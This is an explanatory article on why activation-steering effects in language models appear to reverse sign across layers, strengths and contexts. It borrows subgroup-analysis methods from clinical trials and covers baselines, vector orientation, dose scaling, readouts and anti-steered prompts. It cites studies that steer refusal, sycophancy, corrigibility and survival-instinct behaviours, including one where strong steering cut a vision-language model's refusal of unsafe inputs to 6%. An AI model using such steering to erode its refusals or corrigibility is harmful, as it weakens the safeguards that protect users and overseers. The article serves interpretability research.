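# Interpreting Sign Reversals Across Layers in Interpretability Interventions

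## Steering, layers and effects that change direction

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) amplified individual internal features of Geneformer, a neural network trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov recorded whether the network's output for an immature cell moved toward or away from maturity. The three features tested at layer 17 moved the output toward maturity for every steered cell, while each of the four tested at layer 11 moved it away from maturity for most cells.

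A *sign reversal* is a pair of effects with opposite signs at two layers, two strengths or two contexts, with the intended direction held fixed. When interpretability researchers find one in a language model, it could mean that the network uses the same information differently at different depths. It could also come from how the researcher measured or averaged the effect, or from chance, since anyone who tests thirty layers will see some odd results. Biostatisticians have studied the same problem for decades in drugs that appear to help one group of patients and harm another. Their methods also work for neural networks, with some adjustments.

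### Layers and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the list through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this list as a *residual stream*. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's original numbers and everything the earlier layers have added. Researchers call the numbers at a given point *activations*. There may be a few hundred per token in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

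Layers only add to the residual stream, so whatever enters it stays there until a later layer adds its opposite. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this, perhaps to free up space. A researcher who changes the stream at layer 10 therefore changes the input to every later layer, and the model's final behaviour reflects those layers' responses as well as the original change.

### Adding a vector

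Steering is the simplest way to make such a change. The researcher picks a layer and adds a fixed vector to the activations there while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, v is the *steering vector*, and α is the *steering strength*. The later layers then run as usual on h′. A positive α should push the model toward the behaviour and a negative α away from it. The *steering effect* is the change in a stated measure of the behaviour relative to the unsteered model on the same prompts.

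The standard recipe for v is contrastive activation addition, or CAA. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, wrote pairs of prompts that share a multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. One prompt of the pair ends with the letter of the answer that consents, the other with the letter of the answer that declines. The researchers recorded the activations at the answer letter, subtracted one from the other, and averaged over all N pairs:

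v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, matching answer) − a(question, opposite answer)]

where a is the activation at the layer in question. Since the question is the same in both halves, most of what has nothing to do with the behaviour drops out.

To choose a layer, they steered Llama 2 Chat, a family of open models from Meta, at every layer with α = −1 and α = +1. The largest effects came at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Later researchers still use this scan. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) starts with it and keeps the layer where the score at +1 exceeds the score at −1 by the most, then tests nearby layers at more strengths. A layer where the vector has the opposite of its intended effect ranks last, so researchers can discard a reversal without examining it.

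Im and Li (2025) give a good argument for averaging the differences in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. They prove that, of all single vectors, the mean difference gives the smallest expected squared distance between a shifted "opposite" activation and its "matching" partner. But this result is about activations, averaged over pairs, and they note that it does not guarantee the best outcome for every sample. Some prompts, called *anti-steered prompts*, move opposite to the intended direction even when the average moves correctly.

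Researchers often use two other interventions alongside steering. *Ablation* removes something from the model's computation, usually by setting it to zero. For example, *Line of Sight* (2025) studied models that take images as well as text, and zeroed the residual stream at all image tokens, layer by layer. *Activation patching* replaces an activation with one recorded during a different run of the model.

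Steering and patching can give very different results. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares them on a scale where patching the target activations into all later layers scores 1. In Llama, the mean steering vector scored 0.82, while patching the target activation into a single layer scored −0.015, with an interval that included zero. Someone who steered at one layer and patched at another could easily report opposite signs because the methods differ, so the reversal would be very little evidence about the layers.

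### Effects that differ in size and effects that differ in sign

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 12 points in patients under sixty and by 4 points in older patients. The effect depends on age, which statisticians call an *interaction*. Because the effect has the same sign in both groups, this is a *quantitative interaction*. If the drug instead lowered blood pressure by 12 points in the younger patients and raised it by 4 in the older ones, it would be a *qualitative interaction*, in which the effect is positive in at least one group and negative in at least one other. ACRP's *Treatment Contrast Interaction* makes the same distinction between differences in magnitude and differences in direction, using definitions from the glossary of ICH E9, the international guideline on trial statistics.

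In medicine, a quantitative interaction means everybody should still get the better treatment, even if some patients gain less from it, while a qualitative interaction means different patients need different treatments, as Dusseldorp, Doove and van Mechelen (2015) explain in *Quint*. Gail and Simon (1985) also called these non-crossover and crossover interactions. They published a likelihood ratio test, now known as the Gail–Simon test, of whether effects in several groups truly differ in sign.

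Both kinds of interaction appear in the original CAA experiments. Panickssery and colleagues combined steering with system prompts, which they used to instruct the model to show either the behaviour or its opposite. The table gives the change in the average probability of the matching answer over fifty test questions when α goes from 0 to +1, with Llama 2 13B Chat steered at layer 13.

| Behaviour | No system prompt | Prompt asking for the behaviour | Prompt asking for the opposite |
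|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | +0.26 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| Refusal | +0.08 | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

Corrigibility looks like a quantitative interaction, because the vector helps in every condition but by different amounts. Refusal looks like a qualitative one, because the vector raises refusal except where the system prompt already includes an instruction to refuse. The score fell from 0.95 to 0.92 in that case, but this is weak evidence of a reversal. The test used fifty questions, the published table gives no measure of uncertainty, and a score of 0.95 had almost no room to rise.

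In the sycophancy row, by contrast, the vector moves the behaviour the wrong way in all three contexts, so context doesn't explain the fault. A vector can also have the wrong sign at most of a model's layers, as *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) reports for CAA vectors on three of four tasks.

The estimated effect of a medical treatment can also change direction between patient groups. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* (Tanniou, van der Tweel and colleagues, 2016) describes the CAPRIE trial, which compared the drug clopidogrel with aspirin in patients at risk of heart attack and stroke. Clopidogrel cut the relative risk by 8.7% overall and by 23.8% in patients with peripheral arterial disease. In one of the trial's two other patient groups, the reduction was −3.7%, meaning slightly more events than on aspirin. From the same data,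 the English and Welsh authority concluded that the drug benefited the whole trial population, while the German authority accepted a benefit only for the patients with arterial disease.

### A prompt as a patient

The trial corresponds fairly closely to the steering experiment. The prompt is the patient, the added vector is the treatment, the unsteered run is the control, α is the dose, and the behaviour score is the outcome. Context, such as the system prompt or the topic or language of the question, divides prompts into subgroups. In these terms, the refusal row shows a drug that worked in two subgroups and did slight harm in a third.

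The mapping holds up well for contexts, except that patients in a trial usually belong to one subgroup or the other, whereas the same fifty questions appear under every system prompt in the table. An unusual batch of questions will therefore distort all three columns at once.

Interventions at layer 11 and layer 17 are different treatments applied to the same prompts, because every prompt passes through every layer and the researcher chooses where to intervene. Layers therefore don't correspond to subgroups of patients. If one drug lowers blood pressure and another raises it in the same people, doctors attribute the difference to the drugs rather than to an interaction with a subgroup.

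Interventions at different layers differ more in some experiments than in others, and often even the vector changes. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) computed a separate refusal vector at each layer and injected it at that layer. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) likewise has a separate vector for each behaviour at each of the 32 layers of Qwen3.5-9B. Kendiukhov amplified different features at each layer of Geneformer. In designs like these, a sign change between layers could come from where the researcher intervened or from which vector or features they used, and the layer sweep alone cannot separate the two.

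Using the same vector at every layer removes that ambiguity but leaves others. Panickssery and colleagues added the vector from layer 13 at other layers. It still worked, and at some earlier layers it worked better than at layer 13, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that the model may already have used the relevant information by this depth, so changing it no longer has the same effect. They also found that vectors from distant layers resemble each other less than vectors from neighbouring layers.

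The effective strength of a steering vector also changes with depth. Panickssery and colleagues note among their limitations that residual stream activations tend to grow roughly exponentially from layer to layer. A vector of fixed length is therefore large relative to the activations early in the model and small near the end. CAA vectors computed layer by layer also grow with depth, which helps, but there is no reason to think α = 1 works equally well at every layer. The researchers used one multiplier for the whole sweep and say this could have skewed their choice of best layer.

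A November-style sweep of a single strength would have missed the next example entirely.

*How Far Can You Steer?*, from November 2026, opens with a sweep of that kind, at one strength in each direction. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) describes an agent steered toward calm while it worked on hacking challenges. At layer 15, a strength of +0.2 raised its score by an average of 2.3 percentage points over ten seeds (repeat runs with different random choices), but a strength of +0.4 lowered the score below that of the unsteered agent. At layer 21, the score peaked over a narrower range of strengths. Two researchers comparing these layers at different strengths could therefore correctly report opposite signs for layer 15.

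*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tracks how a push from an early-layer steering vector changes as it travels through the model. By the time it reached distant layers, the push was nearly orthogonal to those layers' own steering vectors, meaning that it had almost no component along them. Orthogonal vectors can still produce the same behaviour, so the researchers also trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15, constrained to be orthogonal to the originals. Neither performed as well. This is decent evidence that steering at different depths can work through different mechanisms.

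The mapping between clinical trials and steering fails in a second way, and this one helps the researcher. In an ordinary parallel-group trial, each patient gets either the drug or the control, so nobody sees how the same patient would have responded to the other. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) stress in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* that even a detailed estimate of the average effect for patients of a given type is not any one patient's own effect. But a researcher can run the same prompt with and without steering, and the first run does not affect the second. If the model always picks its most probable next token (greedy decoding), the difference between the outputs is the effect of steering on that prompt.

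*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses this design. The researchers added αv at layer 40 at every token, decoded greedily, and attributed any difference between outputs to α alone. They included a run at α = 0 to check that the steering software had not changed the answers. With such data, a researcher can count the anti-steered prompts directly, whereas a statistician analyzing a clinical trial would have to infer that some patients responded in the opposite direction. If the model samples its tokens at random, one pair of runs is not enough, because two unsteered runs would also differ. Even when the effects on fifty prompts are known exactly, the effect on another prompt remains unknown.

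### Artifact, chance or mechanism

When a chart shows an effect reversing across layers or contexts, it makes sense to look first for a fault in the measurement or the averaging. Panickssery and colleagues found that large steering multipliers degrade the text. Suppose a researcher counts refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot help". Those phrases disappear when the text becomes incoherent, so the count falls for reasons unrelated to the model's willingness to help. Collecting more prompts would only make this false reversal more statistically convincing, so researchers need to check the measure before running a statistical test.

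Chance can also make an effect appear to change direction. *Analysis and Interpretation of Treatment Effects in Subgroups of Patients*, a 1991 article on clinical trials, advises that apparent qualitative interactions "should generally be disbelieved", since other trials have usually failed to replicate them consistently. Tanniou and colleagues cite a calculation for a drug that has the same true benefit for everyone and a significant overall result. With fifteen subgroups, there is still about a 27% chance that at least one will show an effect in the wrong direction. The ICH E9 guideline, as issued by the FDA, treats most subgroup analyses as exploratory and says they should be labelled that way.

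Small negative results deserve the same suspicion in interpretability as in medicine, although the medical rule of thumb may not apply at full strength to layers, which are different treatments and have more reason to differ. In *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, steering toward calm gave positive averages at all five layers tested from 12 to 24, and −0.1 percentage points at layer 27. The layer 27 figure rests on three seeds, and even the positive averages have intervals that include zero. The gain at layer 15 shrank from 3.4 points to 2.3 when the researchers went from three seeds to ten. The negative average at layer 27 is therefore too weak a reason to look for a circuit that explains it.

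Searching for a mechanism takes the most work, so it should come last. A real mechanism might be a later component that responds to the added vector by writing its opposite into the residual stream, like the cancelling components that Elhage and colleagues describe. If so, disabling that component should shrink or eliminate the reversal.

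## Defining the effect before reading its sign

The sign of an effect in a layer sweep depends on what the researcher subtracted, the direction and strength of the steering vector, and how the researcher scored the output. Changing any of these can flip the sign for reasons unrelated to how the model works, so a negative number doesn't necessarily mean that steering lowered anything. A researcher can decide and record these choices before starting the sweep.

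### What to subtract

A common score in steering work is P(target) − P(anti-target), the probability of a token that signals the behaviour minus the probability of a token that signals its opposite. This score is a level, and the steering effect is the change in it. If the score is −0.30 for the unsteered model and −0.20 with the vector added, the effect is +0.10, so the vector worked even though the model still favours the anti-target token. Azizi and colleagues do not subtract the unsteered score. They classify an input as anti-steered whenever its steered score is below zero, so they would count this one as anti-steered.

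In a layer sweep, every layer shares one unsteered run. If the level is −0.30 in that run, −0.20 with steering at layer 10, and +0.05 with steering at layer 15, the steered levels have opposite signs, but the effects are both positive (+0.10 and +0.35). Comparing levels across contexts is more misleading, because each context has its own unsteered level. If steering under a system prompt lowers the level from +0.40 to +0.25, the level stays positive but the effect is −0.15. Reading the sign of the effect from the steered level would give the wrong answer both here and at layer 10.

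One subtraction fixes this. *How Far Can You Steer?* defines the effect of strength α at layer ℓ as

ΔB(α, ℓ) = B(α, ℓ) − B(0, ℓ)

where B is the average probability of the matching answer over the test questions. The confidence intervals come from resampling the change on each question, so each question serves as its own control. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, also measure side effects as changes from the unsteered model on the same prompts.

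Some researchers subtract the result for a random vector instead, which can change the sign of a small effect. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered text from OLMo, an open language model, and tracked an event category called SOCIAL. At a strength of 16, a random vector lowered the SOCIAL measure by 6.6 percentage points compared with no steering. The real vector scored 23.7 points above the random one, and its negative scored 17.8 points below it, so both effects keep their signs under either baseline. But a vector that scored only 4 points above the random one would be 2.6 points below the unsteered model.

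Random directions don't always have this large an effect. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations rather than adding to them, and rotating in a plane spanned by two random directions had little or no effect in five of six models. It is therefore best to define the effect against the unsteered model and report the random direction's effect beside it.

### Which way the vector points

The subtraction in CAA fixes which way its vector points. Another common method, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the line along which a set of activations varies most. Both v and −v describe that line equally well, and the software returns one of them arbitrarily. A researcher who runs PCA separately at 32 layers without checking the signs could therefore see many reversals caused by the software's arbitrary choice rather than by the model.

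*EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, projects the positive and negative examples onto v, averages each group, and replaces v with −v if the positive average is lower. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) derives a vector that points from slow thinking to fast thinking. It takes about 4,000 pairs, computes slow-to-fast differences for half of them and fast-to-slow differences for the rest, and runs PCA on the mixture. If the slow-to-fast differences have a negative average score on the resulting component, it multiplies the component by −1. A rule of this kind has to be applied at every layer.

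Mixing the two orders lets PCA find the difference that the pairs share. Im and Li point out that if every pair differed by exactly the same vector, the differences would have no variance, and their first principal component would not exist. Reversing half the pairs makes the shared difference vary. With real data and no reversal, PCA finds whatever varies most from pair to pair, which may not be the behaviour. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, found a likely source of this variation, an "answer-polarity" axis that comes from the format of the contrastive questions. This axis splits the pair differences into two clusters but does not help to separate the two classes of example.

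If a component mostly follows such an axis, positive and negative examples will have nearly the same average projection, and noise will determine which way the alignment rule turns the vector. Researchers should therefore report the gap between the two averages at each layer. Where the gap is close to zero, the vector's orientation is unknown, so the sign of its effect means very little.

The vector's orientation also has to come from the examples used to build it, not from the steering results. Flipping the vector at each layer where it lowers the behaviour would hide every reversal.

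Researchers must also decide whether to refit the vector at each layer or carry one vector through the whole sweep. Nguyen and colleagues refit it. In one version of their experiment they steered several layers in turn and recomputed the vectors after each injection, so each later vector depended on the earlier ones. The method in *Selective Steering* (2026) computes a mean-difference vector at every layer, keeps the one with the highest average cosine similarity to the others, and uses it across depth. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites.)

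Refitting the vector at each layer tests whether that layer's own contrast drives the behaviour, while applying a single vector at every layer tests whether one fixed direction has the same effect at every depth. If the single vector has a negative cosine with a layer's own contrast, it pushes against the behaviour as that layer represents it, so a negative effect there is expected. The cosine takes little compute and belongs next to the reported effect.

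### How hard the push is

Nguyen and colleagues steered Llama-8B-Instruct toward conscientiousness at one layer at a time. Steering at early layers left the score near the unsteered baseline, steering at layer 15 raised it, and steering at some other layers lowered it below the baseline. This is a sign reversal measured against the right baseline with a consistent orientation. But by default they used raw mean-difference vectors with α = 1, so the steering strength varied with depth and may have been too strong at the layers where the score fell.

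A fairer comparison expresses the push as a fraction of the activations it is added to. *How Far Can You Steer?* uses

η = |α| · m / r

where m is the length of the steering vector at that layer and r is the average length of the unsteered activations. A push of length 10 is 20% of an activation of length 50 but only 5% of one of length 200. When the researcher compared how steering one behaviour affected another at seven depths, η stayed at 0.20 throughout.

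*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the push by each token's own activation instead:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v̂

where ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. The two formulas can give very different doses to the same token. As *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) shows, the first token of a prompt can have a disproportionately long activation in Llama and Qwen models. Scaling by each token's own length gives that token a huge push. Averaging over all tokens, including the first, inflates r and makes the dose at every other token look smaller than it is. A stated dose needs a list of the tokens that receive it and the tokens behind the average.

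Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* that raw units can distort comparisons between models. Across Qwen3 models of different sizes, the length of the raw steering vector ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, with no clear relation to model size. In raw units, larger models looked easier to steer. The trend disappeared when the researchers corrected only the units, only the readout, or only the choice of layer and strength. Their corrected estimate still allows a moderate upward trend, so the result is stronger evidence against the original measurement than against the idea that larger models are easier to steer.

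Using equal doses isn't enough either, because the effect can rise and then fall as steering strength increases. Wu and colleagues found that the effect peaked at low to intermediate strengths, then declined as stronger steering degraded the output.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain part of this mathematically. They study a simplified model that has learned its training probabilities perfectly, with a vocabulary that splits into separate concepts. Each token z has a log-odds value M(z), its average log probability after contexts that express the target concept minus its average after contexts that don't. It follows from their definitions that steering reweights the tokens:

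p(z, α) ∝ p(z, 0) · exp(α·M(z))

The rate at which a token's probability changes with α is then

p(z, α) · [M(z) − M̄(α)]

where M̄(α) is the average log-odds under the steered distribution. A token gains probability as long as its own log-odds beat this average. But steering moves probability toward tokens with high log-odds, so the average keeps climbing, and once it overtakes a token, that token starts to lose. Only the tokens with the highest log-odds of all keep rising. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the target concept as a whole also keeps rising, along an S-shaped curve.

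In an invented example, the target concept is joy and the vocabulary has three words, "happy", "joyful" and "table", with log-odds of 1, 2 and −1.

| α | "happy" | "joyful" | "table" | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A researcher who tracks only "happy" finds an effect of +0.26 at α = 1 and −0.03 at α = 3. The sign reverses even though the model's output becomes more joyful with every increase in α.

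Real transformers behave less regularly, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in individual tokens across eleven language models. The concept as a whole mostly followed the S-curve. In some exceptions, a punctuation mark became the most likely next token and the output degenerated.

They also prove that when α is very large, a transformer's output depends only on the steering vector and no longer on the prompt. This can produce a convincing false interaction. Suppose the vector forces a 50% refusal rate whatever the prompt is. The refusal rate then falls by 40 points in a context that started at 90% and rises by 40 points in one that started at 10%. The results would show a qualitative interaction between steering and context, even though the steered model's output doesn't depend on the context.

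Karamat, Hassan and Chamon (2026, *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models*) found that a vision-language model's refusal of unsafe inputs rose from 84% to 94% at α = 1 but fell to 6% at α = 4, with the same layers and direction.

Testing one strength per layer is therefore not enough. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then choosing a lower strength that brings out the concept most while keeping the loss of quality acceptable. Wu and colleagues choose layer and strength together on one set of concepts and test them on another. With this method, the share of concepts that passed their tests varied between 71% and 100% across model sizes, compared with 25% to 88% at a fixed layer and strength.

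Both procedures suit someone who wants steering to work. In a study of reversals, though, picking the most effective strength at each layer tends to hide the strengths at which the effect is negative. Testing the same relative doses at every layer and reporting all the results avoids this.

### What the score measures

Wu and colleagues also found that the sign of an effect depended on the method. They switched off neurons selective for one language and measured how much worse the model became at each language. The asymmetry between languages reversed when they selected the neurons with a different method.

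Different readouts can give conflicting results in the same way. A first-token probability registers changes too small to show up in generated text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that sampled text shows no effect until the relevant words become likely enough to appear. If a judge model scores the text, the result also depends on its rubric. It can also depend on whether one averages probabilities or logits (the raw scores from which a model computes probabilities).

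Automatic classifiers add their own errors. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that their keyword classifier caught only 57.5% of refusals, missing soft refusals in particular. They reasonably conclude that they overestimated how much steering each feature needs. The problem is more serious when interpreting signs, because the keyword count can fall if steering makes a model refuse more often but more gently.

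Khan and colleagues filter out incoherent text by removing any output that has fewer than five tokens, repeats a token more than fifteen times in a row, or is very improbable under the unsteered model. At layer 20 this removed about 24% of the outputs. Filtering makes sense, but removing only the broken steered outputs can by itself change the sign of an average effect. Suppose the model refuses 50 of 100 prompts without steering. Steering makes 24 of those refusals incoherent and leaves the other 76 answers unchanged. After filtering, the refusal rate is 26 out of 76, or 34%, so steering appears to lower it by 16 points.

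*How Far Can You Steer?* handles this better. It compares negatively steered, unsteered, and positively steered outputs for each prompt, and excludes all three if any of them fails to finish. This removed 12 of 288 sets, all from Llama 3.1. Seven had unfinished outputs when steered away from refusal, and five when steered toward hallucination. These counts are worth reporting because they show that one sign caused more unfinished outputs than the other.

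Combined scores protect against broken text but can hide the sign of the behaviour. Yang and colleagues rate each response from 0 to 2 for concept expression (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F), and compute an overall score

O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which is zero if any rating is zero. Gibberish that mentions the concept therefore scores nothing. Now suppose steering raises C from 1 to 2 and lowers both I and F from 2 to 1. The overall score falls from 1.5 to 1.2, so its effect is negative even though the concept became clearer. Yang and colleagues also report the components, and the sign of a steering effect should come from the component that measures the behaviour.

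In multiple-choice tests, a vector may push the model toward one fixed label, say "A", whatever the question. If "A" is the matching answer to 70% of the questions in one context and 30% in another, the push raises the score in the first and lowers it in the second. The checklist in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) includes plotting how often the model gives each label before and after steering, and comparing the vector with the cruder method of adding a constant to the label's logit. If the constant has the same effect, the reversal comes from how the matching answers are distributed across labels. Balancing the labels within every context prevents most of this.

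### The mirror test

The *mirror test* separates effects that depend on the vector's direction from general disruption. The researcher runs every prompt three times, at +α, 0 and −α, and keeps the layer, tokens and decoding the same. The two effects are

e(+) = B(+α) − B(0)

e(−) = B(−α) − B(0)

and they combine into

directional part = [e(+) − e(−)] / 2

disruption part = [e(+) + e(−)] / 2

The directional part is large when the behaviour follows the vector, so that reversing the vector reverses the effect. The disruption part is large when any push of that size damages the output, so that both signs move the score the same way. The audit *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) reports effects of +4.23 for a vector and −3.90 for its exact negative. The directional part is (4.23 + 3.90)/2 = 4.07 and the disruption part is (4.23 − 3.90)/2 = 0.17, so almost all of the effect depends on direction.

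The free-text results in *How Far Can You Steer?* are less clear-cut. A judge model scored each behaviour from 0 to 4 and was not told which responses came from steered runs. The table gives the average scores and the two parts computed from them.

| Behaviour | Negative steering | Unsteered | Positive steering | e(+) | e(−) | Directional part | Disruption part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
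| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | +0.48 | −0.94 | +0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | −0.11 | −0.37 | +0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | 1.86 + 0.22 | 1.86 | 1.86 + 0.22 | +0.22 | +0.22 | 0.00 | +0.22 |

Someone who tested only positive steering would report that the refusal vector lowers refusal. The mirror test instead suggests that the vector still points toward refusal, but a general loss outweighs its effect. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score by about the same amount, so there is no evidence of directional control.

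These numbers are more useful as an illustration of the arithmetic than as evidence. The study chose the strength separately for each direction, so the pairs are not exact opposites. The averages also pool four models, with 24 prompts per behaviour, and nobody checked the judge's scores against human ratings.

The directional part equals [B(+α) − B(−α)]/2. B(0) cancels out, so an unsuitable baseline cannot change its sign. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, the directional part at strength 16 is 20.7 points whether the baseline is no steering or the random direction. The usual CAA layer scan subtracts the score at −1 from the score at +1, so it measures twice the directional part and discards the disruption.

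At small strengths α, the effect is roughly aα + bα², where a and b are constants. The directional part is aα and the disruption part is bα², so halving the strength should halve the first and quarter the second. A researcher can check this by testing two or three strengths. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove, in their simplified model, that steering's harm to general next-token prediction starts out proportional to α², with no linear term. Vectors with opposite signs therefore do equal harm at small strengths, and the disruption part measures this shared harm.

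The name "disruption part" can mislead, though. If a refusal score starts at 0.95, rises by 0.03 under positive steering and falls by 0.40 under negative steering, the disruption part is −0.185. Here that value reflects the score's lack of room to rise, not a disrupted model. Only reading the text can show whether the model was still coherent.

A large directional part can also mislead. A vector that pushes the model toward the label "A" passes the mirror test, because reversing the vector reverses the push. At very large strengths, v and −v drive the model to two different outputs that both ignore the prompt. These outputs may well score differently, which produces a directional part that comes entirely from broken text. The mirror test is suited only to strengths at which the output still makes sense.

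The directional part is the quantity to compare across layers. If it changes sign at equal relative doses, the most common measurement faults do not explain the reversal. If only e(+) changes sign, dose or damage is the more likely explanation.

### One effect, written out

A definition for a refusal study might read as follows, with the numbers adapted to the model and the budget:

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers the same 200 listed prompts in every run, with greedy decoding and at most 512 new tokens. At each layer from 8 to 24, the steering vector v is the mean activation over 275 refusing answers minus the mean over their 275 complying partners, scaled to length 1, so it always points from complying to refusing regardless of the steering results. The researcher adds ±ηr·v at every generated token, with η = 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, where r is the average length of unsteered activations at that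 layer, measured on generated tokens from separate calibration prompts. B is the share of prompts that the model refuses, according to a classifier checked against human labels on both steered and unsteered text. If any of a prompt's three outputs (unsteered, +v and −v) meets the written rule for incoherence, the researcher excludes all three from B, and reports the number of incoherent outputs under each sign. At each layer and η, e(+) and e(−) are the changes in B from the unsteered run on the same prompts. The directional part of the effect is [e(+) − e(−)]/2, and the disruption part is [e(+) + e(−)]/2. A candidate sign reversal is a pair of layers whose directional parts have opposite signs at the same η.

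## Reversals hidden or created by averaging

The average effect of steering can be positive even when steering moves many prompts in the wrong direction. The average can also change sign between two layers even though nearly every prompt responds the same way at both. Fixing the baseline and the readout in advance prevents neither problem, because both come from averaging across prompts.

Researchers still often take the sign of an effect from the average alone. For example, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) predicts whether steering toward one behaviour will amplify or suppress another, and takes the sign of that effect from slopes averaged over all prompts.

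### Prompts that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to study how the effect of a steering vector varies from prompt to prompt. They applied CAA to 40 multiple-choice datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They scored each question by its logit difference,

m = logit(matching answer) − logit(opposite answer)

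at seven strengths from −1.5 to +1.5, and fitted a straight line to the seven scores. A negative slope means that the vector works backwards on that question. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. The seven strengths are symmetric around zero, so the slope, like the directional part of the mirror test, leaves out any harm that both signs share. General disruption of that kind therefore doesn't explain these anti-steered prompts.

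The distribution of slopes also varied by dataset. In a dataset on corrigibility, where steering worked well, the slopes formed a single cluster. Where steering worked poorly, they more often formed two clusters, and in some datasets one cluster was negative. If the average slope falls between two clusters, it isn't typical of the slopes in either.

Part of the variation came from the letter and wording of the answers. Tan and colleagues had assigned the letters A and B at random so that the vector would not simply encode the difference between them. Steering still worked better when the matching answer had a particular letter (B in the corrigibility dataset, A in one about self-awareness), or when it was "Yes" rather than "No". This *steerability bias* affects how far the score moves rather than where it starts, so correcting for the model's ordinary preference for a letter doesn't remove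 it. These features of the answers explained much of the variance between questions in some datasets, but in others most of the variance remained unexplained.

This bias can give the average effect opposite signs in two contexts if the matching answer is A more often in one than in the other, just as a plain push toward one label can.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better training prompts would help. They built CAA vectors from seven types of prompt, which combined an answer letter, an instruction and five worked examples in different ways. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13, mostly with α = 1, using 250 training and 500 test samples for each of 36 datasets. No prompt type clearly outperformed the others. The share of anti-steered prompts ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. The table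 also includes figures from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same experiments. The ranges in the table cover the seven prompt types.

| Datasets | Average change in logit difference | Anti-steered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Six most steerable | +2.12 to +3.15 | 9.5% to 22.5% |
| All 36 | Positive for every prompt type | 29% to 43% |
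| Six least steerable | Negative for some prompt types | About half |

A large share of prompts can be anti-steered even if the model handles all prompts by the same mechanism. If the effects follow a single bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share below zero is Φ(−μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, one third of the prompts will be anti-steered when the mean is 0.43 standard deviations above zero. A vector unrelated to the behaviour could easily move about half of the prompts each way, so the bottom row of the table is fairly weak evidence of reversal. Two clearly separated clusters are better evidence that different kinds of prompt respond differently, although answer layout is the first explanation to check.

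Published frequencies are also hard to compare because researchers count different things. Braun and colleagues count prompts whose score falls at a single positive strength, so their count can include general disruption. Azizi and colleagues use only the steered score, not how much steering changed it. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (Becker, Chu and Lao, 2026) uses "anti-steerable" for prompts that resist steering rather than for prompts where its effect reverses.

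### Which prompts go wrong

Im and Li looked separately at test questions on which the unsteered model already favoured the matching answer. On these questions, CAA lowered the average probability of that answer in all seven datasets, by 7 to 53 percentage points. Over all the test questions, CAA still scored higher than the three other steering methods. They attribute the drop to CAA's objective, which is to move "opposite" activations toward "matching" ones and doesn't cover activations that already match.

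The pull toward a common score that very strong steering can produce can't be the full explanation. In the survival-instinct dataset, the questions that already favoured the matching answer lost 53 points, so they must have ended at 47% or less on average. The average over all questions after steering was 62%. If both figures come from the same steering strength, the questions that started lower finished above those that started higher, which a pull toward a common score would not produce.

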